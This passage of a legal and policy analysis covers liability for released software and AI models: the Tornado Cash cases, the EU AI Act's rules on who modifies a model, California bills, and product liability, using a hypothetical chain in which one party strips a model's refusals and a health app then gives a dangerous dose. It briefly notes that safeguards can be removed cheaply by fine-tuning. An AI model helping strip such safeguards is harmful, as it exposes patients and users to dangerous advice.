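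In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean hackers, had used it to launder stolen currency. Americans could no longer legally deal with its smart contracts, including at least twenty that nobody could change. Six users sued, including one who had used Tornado Cash to donate to the Ukrainian war effort without becoming a target for Russian hackers.

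The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court in November 2024, held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must have at least some power to keep others out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money under the sanctions.

The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which offers the same deal to anyone who puts in money. Willett replied that a vending machine's owner can restock, move or unplug it, whereas Tornado Cash's developers could do none of this with the pools. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from its software, as a patent owner does. But the fees came from the relayer list, which people could change, and Willett found no evidence that the organization itself received any.

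The court therefore considered control separately for each piece of software, which is sensible when a project has a fixed core and adjustable parts around it. But Willett did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that the Treasury could sanction, and the case did not concern the founders' liability. He also accepted that the ruling meant the Treasury could not sanction some harmful technology, and said that only Congress could change that.

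### Storm: what the founder still controlled

Prosecutors in New York had charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They continued the case after *Van Loon*, and the trial began in July 2025.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the two sides at the trial seemed to agree that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it legitimately. The sides disagreed about his part in what the criminals did.

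The prosecutors argued that Tornado Cash was a service that Storm and his co-founders ran and promoted. According to the summary of their case in the DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), it processed over $1 billion from crimes and earned the founders more than $12 million. The prosecutors said that Storm could have added strong safeguards and chose not to. The defence described Tornado Cash as finished software. It said that users kept control of their own money, the pools ran by themselves, and Storm had no power over them when criminals made their deposits. His lawyers also pointed to safeguards the developers had tried, such as blocking visitors from certain places. These safeguards seem slightly at odds with the claim that he could do nothing, but both can be true if the blocks applied to the website and the claim concerned the pools.

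On 6 August 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two counts. The version of the offence in this charge covers moving funds that the defendant knows to come from a crime, or that are meant to support one, whether or not the business lacked a licence.

Mayer Brown infers that Storm's argument about lack of control did not persuade the jury. That is plausible for the count on which it convicted him. But juries do not give reasons, and the same argument was available on the two counts on which jurors could not agree. The verdict shows at most that giving up control of the central code did not protect Storm completely.

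Storm's conviction may not last, either. In September 2025, he asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that failing to prevent a crime is not the same as agreeing to help with it. She heard arguments in April 2026. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reports that the defence again denied that he had any operational control over transactions, while prosecutors said he had helped and profited from money laundering. The judge had not yet ruled when The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) appeared in late August, but she had set a retrial on the two undecided counts for 26 April 2027.

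Storm has complained of a double standard. Court documents show that Chainalysis, a company that helped the government trace the money, worked as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 and earned fees from it. His complaint raises a problem for any test based on control, though it does not show that he is innocent. A relayer chooses to submit a particular withdrawal, so it arguably has more control over that withdrawal than the pool's author does.

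When someone runs a cryptocurrency mixer as an ordinary service, the dispute is usually about who that person is. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The court considered whether the evidence reliably linked him to the service and whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right place.

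### Pertsev: giving up control as a design choice

The District Court of East Brabant, in the Netherlands, took a very different view of the makers of the same pools. In May 2024 it sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the Dutch judiciary's summary, says the court counted $1.2 billion in Ether from 36 thefts.

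Pertsev said that users were responsible for any abuse and that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent it. The court answered that Tornado Cash worked exactly as he and his co-founders had designed it, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one. heise's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash* quotes the judgment as saying that the fixed, automatic operation of the pools resulted from "deliberate decisions by the designers". On this view, Pertsev's responsibility extended to his own inability to intervene.

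The court also held Pertsev responsible because he had taken part in chats about stolen currency going into Tornado Cash and kept improving the software until his arrest in August 2022. The DAO did not relieve him of responsibility, because its decisions affected only later versions and the founders had kept enough votes to control it. They had voted on some decisions without telling the other voters in advance. The developers later added scripts to block certain accounts, but a launderer could avoid the block by using another account or switching the scripts off.

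It is hard to tell how much of this the conviction depended on. Someone who finished a protocol, gave up all control over it and stopped working on it would have a better defence than Pertsev, who was still working on his protocol three years later. But the court's remark about building in safeguards would apply to both of them.

Judith de Boer, the lawyer handling Pertsev's appeal, attacks the court's reasoning in *Tornado Cash* (2024), published by Hertoghs Advocaten. Under Dutch law, people commit a crime jointly only if they work together closely and consciously, and Pertsev had no contact with the thieves. She argues that the court avoided this requirement by treating the software as the launderer and its makers as responsible for what the software did. She writes that the driver causes an accident, not the car. She also asks what Pertsev could have done at the time of each transaction,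 when nobody could stop the pools. In the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, a report on a 2026 panel, she asks whether somebody should be responsible "in eternity" for code that they cannot change.

De Boer is right that the court needed to connect what Pertsev knew to what he did, and when. What Pertsev knew in 2022 about thefts that went through the pools cannot make it a crime to have written the pools' code in 2019. The car comparison is weaker, because a carmaker does not normally keep improving a car after learning that bank robbers prefer it. The appeal has no hearing date, though the panel's moderator hoped for one in 2027.

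### Uniswap and the makers of trading protocols

Judge Failla had already considered a related question in a private lawsuit. Uniswap is a protocol for swapping digital tokens, and anyone can offer a new token on it. Nessa Risley and other investors lost money on tokens that turned out to be scams. They could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, the company behind the protocol, along with its founder and several of its investors.

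In *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2023), Judge Failla dismissed the case, comparing it to suing the developer of a self-driving car because somebody had used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with her about the federal securities claims and sent the state-law claims back to her. She dismissed those too in March 2026.

Uniswap Labs had kept some control. It ran a website for trading on the protocol and could decide which tokens to show there. The investors' case was unusually sympathetic, because they had lost money and had nobody else to sue. Even so, the company's partial control did not make it liable for a fraud that strangers committed on the protocol.

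The CFTC was much stricter about websites. In September 2023 it settled with three companies that had built trading protocols. Opyn paid a penalty of $250,000, ZeroEx $200,000 and Deridex $100,000. Uniswap Labs settled a year later for $175,000. In the ZeroEx and Uniswap Labs cases, the CFTC objected to tokens that multiply the gains and losses on a digital currency. Other people had created and issued these tokens, but customers could trade them through the companies' websites. All four companies settled, so no court tested the CFTC's view. Commissioner Mersinger dissented, as she had in the Ooki case.

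Uniswap Labs won against the investors but paid the regulator a penalty. The two results are compatible because a regulator can penalize a company for offering a forbidden product without showing that the company caused anyone's loss.

Congress has considered protecting developers who cannot move their customers' money. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital currency markets, with a provision that such developers would not be money transmitters. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden introduced a separate bill for the same purpose in January 2026. The Justice Department had said in April 2025 that it would stop charging regulatory violations such as unlicensed money transmission in digital currency cases, but Storm still went on trial three months later.

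### How well the cases support a rule about control

One possible rule based on these cases is that people who release a technology are responsible for harm they could have prevented with a power they kept, if they knew or should have known of the danger. They would not be responsible for what they can no longer influence.

The idea that control can bring responsibility has fair support. The CFTC's settlements depended partly on the companies' websites, and in the Ooki case the token holders decided how to use keys that could pause trading. But *Risley* shows that a court may require more than control. So does a Supreme Court ruling that Storm's lawyers have cited, which found that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its service. Cox could disconnect customers, a power that Storm says he lacked.

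The idea that people without control are not responsible has less support. *Van Loon* is the best authority for it, but the court decided only what the Treasury could block. The Dutch court rejected the idea outright, and Storm's jury heard it argued at length but still convicted him on one count. Both were criminal cases against people still involved with their software, and both results could change.

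None of these cases involved a physical injury, and only *Risley* and the case against Cox were private claims for money. A court deciding the patient's case could use them to consider what control means, but it would not have to follow any of them when deciding who pays.

### What does not carry over to an injured patient

*Van Loon* depended on the meaning of "property" in a sanctions law, but the patient does not have to prove that anyone owns the model. Sanctions also forbid future dealings with a person or thing, while the patient wants money for something that has already happened.

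Tornado Cash also differs technically from a model because its pools exist in one shared place, the Ethereum blockchain, where nobody can switch them off. A model does nothing until somebody loads a copy onto a machine, and that person can stop it. Courts therefore face a somewhat different problem with a modified model, because somebody controls each running copy even though nobody can recall them all.

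Storm's conviction depended on the movement of money. Whether a developer ever holds customers' funds is central to the debate over money transmission, but nothing about model weights corresponds to holding funds. The CLARITY Act provision would not protect A from the patient's claim either, since it concerns who counts as a money transmitter.

Conspiracy also requires an agreement, and the Dutch prosecutors had to prove criminal intent, but a patient who sues for carelessness has to prove neither. If Judge Failla acquits Storm because he never agreed to help criminals, the ruling would be little help in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. Another difference is that the people who misused Tornado Cash were thieves acting deliberately. In the health app case, nobody wanted the patient to take a dangerous dose, so A, B and C cannot point to a criminal as the obvious person to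 blame.

### What A, B, C and D could still have done

D had by far the most control. It chose the model, wrote the instructions that the app sends with every question, and could have blocked answers that name a dose. It could also have shut the app down after the first complaint. D is responsible under any version of the rule, as long as it knew or should have known of the danger.

Nothing A does to its own download page would affect the app. If A also sells hosted access, it can close a customer's account, but D is not a customer. A gated download would not have helped much. It would have let A refuse B if B had applied under a real name and admitted planning to remove the model's refusals. Once B had a copy, C and D no longer needed A's approval.

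Suppose instead that D had rented the model from A's servers. A could then have seen dangerous answers going out, warned D, or changed the model for every customer overnight. If A had received forty reports of wrong doses in May and done nothing, and the patient had been injured in July, the patient would have a strong argument based on control, because A knew of the danger and could have reduced it quickly. With downloaded weights, A could do little more than issue a warning after receiving the same reports.

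B is anonymous and can delete an upload that C has already copied. Nothing B does after that changes the merge.

C's control over D's app depends on how the app loads the merged model, which C might never learn. If D saved a copy to its own machine, C has no more control over it than B does. But some programs fetch a model by name from its public page and use whatever version is there. If D's app does this each time it restarts, C can change the behaviour of a commercial health service by uploading a new file, or break it by deleting the page, without having asked for that control.

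It would be harsh to make C responsible for that reason alone. A hobbyist who doesn't know that the app exists has no reason to monitor it, and D could have avoided the problem by pinning the app to one version. It would be less harsh if D had written to C about the wrong doses and C had promised a correction but left the faulty file in place. C would then have known of the danger, could easily have removed it, and would have led D to rely on the correction.

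On the original facts, a rule based on control makes only D responsible. That is reasonable as an answer to who should have stopped the app, but it may not fully compensate the patient. If D has $200,000 and no insurance, the patient bears the remaining $800,000, even though A can probably pay.

### Can a developer escape by giving up control?

If responsibility depended only on retained control, developers would have a good reason to give up control. Suppose two companies have identical models. One offers its model only through its own servers, checks for dangerous answers and can cut off any customer. The other publishes the weights and stops offering support. If both models then recommended the same wrong dose to someone, the first company would have to explain why it did not step in, while the second could truthfully say it had no way to. The law would then favor the company that took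 fewer precautions.

This objection is serious, and the protocol cases suggest that it arises in practice. One of the bZx founders told users that once the project handed over control, it could do little in response to regulators' requests. Tornado Cash's founders gave up control of the pools but kept an interest in the project's tokens.

The Dutch court looked at the moment when the founders still had a choice. Before release, a developer has complete control and can test the model for longer, let a few outsiders try it, offer hosted access first, or decide not to publish the weights. Releasing them is also a choice, and the developer can foresee that it will lose control afterwards.

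That answer is persuasive, but it demands more of a model developer than of a protocol maker. Pertsev could have kept a key that paused the pools, whereas no one has found an equivalent for released weights. Saying that A should have built in a way to intervene may therefore amount to saying that A should not have released the weights. A court might sometimes be right to say so, but it would need to weigh the danger against the benefits of open models. It would then be deciding whether A was careless to release the weights, and whether A kept control over them does not settle that question.

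Developers can reply that nobody should have to answer for what they cannot stop, which is a fair point about duties to act. It would be pointless to order A to correct D's copy, or to fine A every day until it did. But A's lack of control now does not by itself free A of responsibility for what it did earlier. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill is responsible for pushing it, even though they cannot stop it halfway. The comparison makes the patient's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because B, C and D each made a decision between A's release and the injury, while nobody else acts on the boulder as it rolls.

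Keeping control is not always more responsible. The bZx hacker used a stolen private key, and a protocol without such a key could not have lost money that way. Similarly, a hospital may prefer open weights because it can run the model on its own machines, where no outside company can alter or withdraw it. A court that treated every surrender of control as an attempt to avoid the law would also penalize surrenders that bring these benefits.

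Lack of control is a good defence if A is accused of failing to act after release, but a poor one if A is accused of releasing the model in that form. Whether the release was careless depends heavily on what A knew at the time, as Pertsev's continued work on Tornado Cash illustrates. If A learns in May that modified versions of its model recommend dangerous doses, that knowledge cannot make last year's release careless. But if A publishes the weights of a stronger model with the same weakness in September, it is making a new decision with full control over the files, and must justify it in light of what it learned in May.

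## When a modifier takes on regulatory duties

Besides looking at who controls a model, a regulator could treat someone who changes a released model enough as the maker of a new one. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, uses this idea to decide who must document a model and manage its risks. A separate EU law covers compensation for defective products.

### Who counts as a provider

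The Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the total for training is the model's training compute.

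A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. Its provider must also test for and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

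A is the provider of the original model, and Hugging Face does not become its provider by hosting it. D is the provider of an AI system, the health app. That role carries separate duties, which are heavier if the app falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. D could also become the provider of the model, without changing any weights, if A had clearly excluded the EU when it released the model and D built the app for European customers.

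B and C are harder to place, because the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider.

### The one-third threshold

The Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification makes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This applies only to independent modifiers, so if a developer pays a contractor to fine-tune its model, the result is still the developer's.

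For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines give a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the weights. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose A trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, about 2.1 × 10²⁴. B then fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens, which took about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold.

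| Step | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| B's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| C's merge | None | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |

At the speed the guidelines give for an H100, a widely used AI chip, A's training would take one chip about 3.5 million hours, and B's fine-tuning would take less than 2.5 hours. Yet B's change probably increased the risk more than any other step, because it removed the model's refusals.

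Compute is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a model after it has been trained. Most of the methods tested raised the model's scores more than training it with five times as much compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

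The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect measure, but prefers it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute, rather than a fixed number, because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. It also expects that anyone who passes the threshold has used a lot of data, which makes duties about copyright and training data relevant. This reasoning is reasonable for documentation duties, since there is little need for a public summary of B's 10 million tokens, but the threshold does not measure what made B's version dangerous.

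The threshold is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat B as a provider. That seems unlikely, because modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to a Commission question-and-answer page, and few modifications currently pass the threshold, according to the guidelines. B and C could also argue that they never put anything on the market, since the Act's definition requires a commercial activity. Giving a model away can still be commercial, but a hobbyist with no business has a fair case.

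### When the original figure is secret

If a modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the one-third threshold with a fixed number. This number is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

A's model is below 10²⁵, so the second figure would normally apply. This is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or 79 billion tokens for a model of this size, and is 63 times lower than the real threshold. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes A's model on 100 billion tokens of medical text. If A has published its token count, the group is far below the threshold. If A has kept it secret and the group cannot estimate it, the same fine-tuning passes the threshold and probably makes the group a provider, with new duties.

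### What the new provider must do

A modifier who becomes a provider takes on only some of A's duties. The hospital group would have to document its own changes, but not A's original training. Its copyright policy and summary of training data would cover only the medical text it added. If the group were based outside the EU, it would also need an EU representative.

The rules are stricter if the original model poses systemic risk. The modified model then counts as posing systemic risk too, and the new provider must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

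Providers of open-source models do not have to keep technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk.

To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must, besides publishing the weights, license people to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model, and publish information about its design and use. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires separate permission above a certain number of users. The provider also can't charge for the model. If A's licence demanded 5% of revenue from commercial users, as in the earlier example, A would lose the exemptions. A licence may, however, forbid especially dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate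 and do not discriminate.

As a result, someone who modifies an ordinary model and publishes it under a genuinely free licence may take on few duties by passing the threshold. They would owe a copyright policy and a summary of the data they added, but a deployer could not learn from either whether the model gives safe doses.

The guidelines also cover models developed for a consortium. If the consortium puts the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the consortium itself. This helps identify the provider for the consortium of universities and companies discussed earlier, which has a steering committee and probably a lead member, but not for A, B, C and D, because nobody coordinates them.

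### What changed in 2026

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. If A released its model before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that A would not have to retrain the model if that were impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

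The EU also amended the Act itself. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If A had built the health app, the AI Office would supervise both the app and the model. D built the app on somebody else's model, so this part of the amendment does not affect D.

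The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission says it will follow them when it enforces the Act, so a modifier would be unwise to ignore them.

### Ten modifiers in a row

Suppose ten people modify A's model one after another, and each uses 10% of the original compute, or 6.3 × 10²³ operations. If the Commission measures each of them alone, none reaches a third of the original compute, so none becomes a provider. Together they have used as much compute as A did. The tenth version may behave very differently from the original, but no one after A has had to document anything.

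To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. A's training and the first six modifications add up to about 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit, so the model now counts as posing systemic risk. The sixth modifier took it past the limit with only a tenth as much training as A did. A provider must notify the Commission, but the sixth modifier appears not to be a provider, and A may not know that this version exists.

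An earlier draft of the guidelines, the Commission's consultation document of April 2025, addressed this case. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, it would have made a modifier a provider if the combined compute passed 10²⁵ for the first time. Hacker and Holweg supported this rule because it would stop people from avoiding the duties by dividing the work among several parties. The final guidelines' section on modifiers does not include it. The Commission might still pursue the sixth modifier for causing a significant change in systemic risk, but that modifier could not have predicted this from the one-third threshold.

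Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that the guidelines also do not address what happens when one modifier makes several changes, and it advises companies to keep a running total. That is sensible, because a company could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into four smaller ones. Adding up the work of independent modifiers is harder to justify. The tenth modifier would take on duties because of what the previous nine did, perhaps without being able to find out how much compute they used.

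### How to count a merge

C merged two models by averaging them, which takes two multiplications and one addition per weight. This came to about 210 billion operations, ten trillion times less than the threshold. C also did no training. C is even further than B from being a provider under the compute test.

The guidelines list merging among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, but they explain how to count it only in the instructions for calculating whether a model poses systemic risk. Those instructions count the compute that trained the weights being combined. In C's case, both of the merged models probably descend from A's, so it is unclear whether to count A's training once or twice. Adding the two parents' totals would count it twice and give about 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit for systemic risk. Counting it once would give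 only slightly more than 6.3 × 10²⁴.

The Commission doesn't specify how to count shared training when two merged models have a common ancestor. Counting it once makes more sense, because A did it only once. Otherwise anyone could produce a model classified as having systemic risk by averaging two nearly identical copies of A's model, which would add no new ability. Even if the merged model did pose systemic risk, that would not settle whether C was its provider.

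### Who documents the smaller changes?

If B is not a provider, somebody else might still have to document B's version. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible for changes below the threshold, unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. It recommends that providers use contracts to make modifiers report their changes. But it acknowledges that an open-source provider could lose its exemptions by adding conditions, and the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything.

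This reading is doubtful for open-weight models. The guidelines treat later work by A, or on A's behalf, as part of the same model, but state that different considerations apply when someone else modifies it. Hacker and Holweg also argue that it makes little sense to impose duties on an original provider who often doesn't know about the modification. A could hardly describe changes made by an anonymous stranger. More likely, nobody has to document B's version.

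### Adding a check for danger

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management, consider three ways to decide which modifications matter. One is to treat every fine-tune as substantial unless tests show that the risk has not materially changed. This would fit the Act's focus on risk but would heavily burden small modifiers. Another is to rely on compute alone, which is simple but misses dangerous changes that take little compute.

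Hacker and Holweg prefer to combine the compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong and whom it could harm. The review draws on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A modifier who passes the compute threshold normally counts as a provider, as does one who stays below it if the review reveals a major new risk.

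On this test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not usually make someone a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear safety agency's files might. Changing the weights to remove a model's safeguards would generally make someone a provider, however little compute it took, so B would be one. C's position is less clear because Hacker and Holweg do not classify merges. But C combined a medical model with one that had lost its refusals, and should have seen from even a brief review that the result might give dangerous medical advice.

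The test handles the four-person chain much better than compute alone, but it has two weaknesses. Hacker and Holweg themselves point out that a small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. A review of foreseeable consequences could easily miss such a change, and a hobbyist may not have the skill or money to test for it. The legal basis is also uncertain, because Hacker and Holweg take the Act's rule on substantial modification of high-risk AI systems and apply it to general-purpose models by analogy, which a court might not accept.

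### Testing the same model at each step

Hacker and Holweg also propose what they call federated compliance, in which the people along a chain share the work of checking a model. The base developer tests the original and publishes the results. Each modifier repeats the tests on the new version, compares the results and investigates any differences. Modifiers also test the model for the use they intend.

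Suppose testers put the same 100 questions about drug doses to every version. A's original gives two dangerous answers, B's version gives three and C's merge gives twenty. The merge then introduced most of the danger, through either the averaging or the medical model, and testing the medical model would help show which. If B's version had already given twenty, B's fine-tuning would be the more likely cause.

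Modifiers could also detect accumulated changes by comparing their version with the original as well as with the one they received. If each of ten modifiers adds two dangerous answers per hundred, none of them sees much change from the previous version, but the tenth version gives twenty more dangerous answers per hundred than the original. Open weights make this comparison easier because anyone who knows which model was the original can download it, but most models on Hugging Face have no declared parent.

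Federated compliance would work best among companies that expect a regulator to check their records. B has no reason to take part, but C might if the tests were free and took an afternoon. For smaller modifiers, Hacker and Holweg suggest simplified reviews and documentation templates. Modifiers currently either count as providers or have no duties, and Hacker and Holweg would add a middle category with lighter duties.

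### The case for and against regulating modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford are more cautious about putting any duties on modifiers, though they see clear advantages. A regulator could act against a dangerous modification without going through the original developer. Well-meaning modifiers would know their legal obligations. Even a simple duty to register would help regulators learn who is modifying models and how.

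Their main concern is the number of people involved. Hugging Face lists more than 500,000 fine-tunes and adapters with a declared parent model. Rules for all of their makers would be expensive to enforce and would burden small companies and individuals most. Some of them would stop publishing, and others would ignore the rules. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to recognise the risks they create. Williams and colleagues mention research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

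Regulating only the original developers would avoid these problems, but it works poorly for open-weight models because a developer cannot supervise modifiers after releasing the weights. Before release, the developer can test how easily others could make the model dangerous, and Williams and colleagues think the law should require developers to consider this.

One proposal is to offer everyone voluntary guidance, place duties on original developers, and monitor modified models more closely to see whether more rules are necessary. If they are, regulators could impose duties on a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable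 or that they had taken effective measures to reduce it.

This would greatly reduce the number of modifiers with duties, because the models 10a Labs found with refusals deliberately removed are a small fraction of all fine-tunes. B would clearly be covered as long as A's model was regulated. But if the rules applied only to models above 10²⁵ operations, A's model would be too small and B would not be covered. C did not remove the safeguards, so C's duties would depend on what C had reason to believe about the merge.

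The proposal targets the right people better than a compute threshold does, but a duty to register would have little effect on someone who uploads under a false name and does not intend to comply. It would work mainly on companies and on hobbyists who want to stay within the law. Williams and colleagues reported in March 2025 that they found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models, possibly because proving that a modification caused the harm is difficult. The shortage of verified cases supports starting with a narrow rule, but it is weak evidence that the risk is small.

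### California's choice between the original developer and the modifier

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have dealt with small modifications directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model would have taken over responsibility for it only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

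Below that level, the original developer would have kept a duty to take reasonable care that modified versions did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths. SB 1047 would have avoided the gap in the EU guidelines, because the original developer of a covered model would have had to account for changes like B's fine-tuning, which needs perhaps $10 of computing. Supporters of open models objected that developers would be held responsible for the actions of strangers they could not control, and might stop releasing weights. But the duty was only to take reasonable care, and a developer can easily foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals, although it would be harder to foresee every merge.

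Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The health app supports his point, since A's model took only about a sixteenth of the compute needed to fall under the bill.

California's later law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 and leaves out the rule on modified versions. It covers developers who themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, counting any later fine-tuning they do. They must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also targets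 large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

None of the four people in the chain would have duties under these state laws. A modifier would need almost 50 times as much compute to fall under California's law as to pass the EU's threshold for A's model.

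## When a modifier becomes the maker of a defective product

The AI Act can expose A to fines, but these do not compensate the patient. Product liability can provide that compensation. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The patient has to prove only the defect, the injury and that the defect caused the injury.

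A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. American courts usually distinguish three kinds of defect: a mistake in making a single item, a design that makes every copy unreasonably dangerous, and a missing or inadequate warning. Copies of a model are normally identical, so the patient would complain about the design or the lack of a warning.

The manufacturer is harder to identify. A made the original weights, B and C each made an altered set, and D built an app around C's.

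### Changes after a product leaves its maker

Strict product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts built it on section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Under that section, a business that sells a defective product is liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". B and C are not in the business of selling models, so strict liability would probably not apply to them.

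Many states hold a product's maker liable even after someone else has changed the product, if the maker could have foreseen the change, but New York is more protective of manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design, because somebody else had substantially altered a safe machine. The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), holding that the maker of a meat grinder might still have to warn people about the danger of using it without its guard, which the owner had removed.

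A language model's refusals are its closest equivalent to a safety gate. In New York, A could argue that B removed them. This defence would be weak in a state that considers foreseeability, since people routinely remove the refusals from open-weight models. Removing them is also very cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise a commercial model's safeguards.

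A warning would help A only if it reached someone who could act on it. The patient will never read A's model card, and D may have read only C's.

### Suppliers of parts

A could also be liable as a component supplier. The leading AI case on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot. She sued the company behind the Character.AI app, its founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a language model called LaMDA.

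Under the rule the court applied, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component can also be liable if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm.

Judge Anne Conway held that Garcia would have had no component claim against Google if the app's makers had only used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. She cited a case in which brand-name drug manufacturers did not become suppliers of a part when a generic drug company copied their labels. But Conway kept Google in the case because Garcia also alleged that the company had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had provided computing hardware that the product could not have existed without.

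The remark about public technology gives A only limited support because the comparison with drug labels is imperfect. D's app runs weights descended from A's own file rather than imitating a method that A published. A has a better argument that its weights were not defective when it released them and that it had nothing to do with the app. If A had sent engineers to help D integrate the model into the app, A could be liable even if the model was sound.

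### Is the app a product?

Courts generally don't treat ideas, words or information as products. Judge Conway therefore treated the Character.AI app as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and used human mannerisms such as stuttering, all of which were design choices even though the harm came through conversation.

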